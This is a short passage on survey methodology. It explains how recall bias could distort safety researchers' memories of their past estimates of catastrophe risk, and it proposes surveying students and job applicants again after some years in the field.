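People may answer the last question inaccurately because they tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. A safety researcher who now puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% may remember saying 25% ten years ago when the real figure was 10%. Researchers would then overestimate the effect of selection and underestimate the influence of the job. A better design would survey students and job applicants now, then survey them again after they have spent some years in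 the field.
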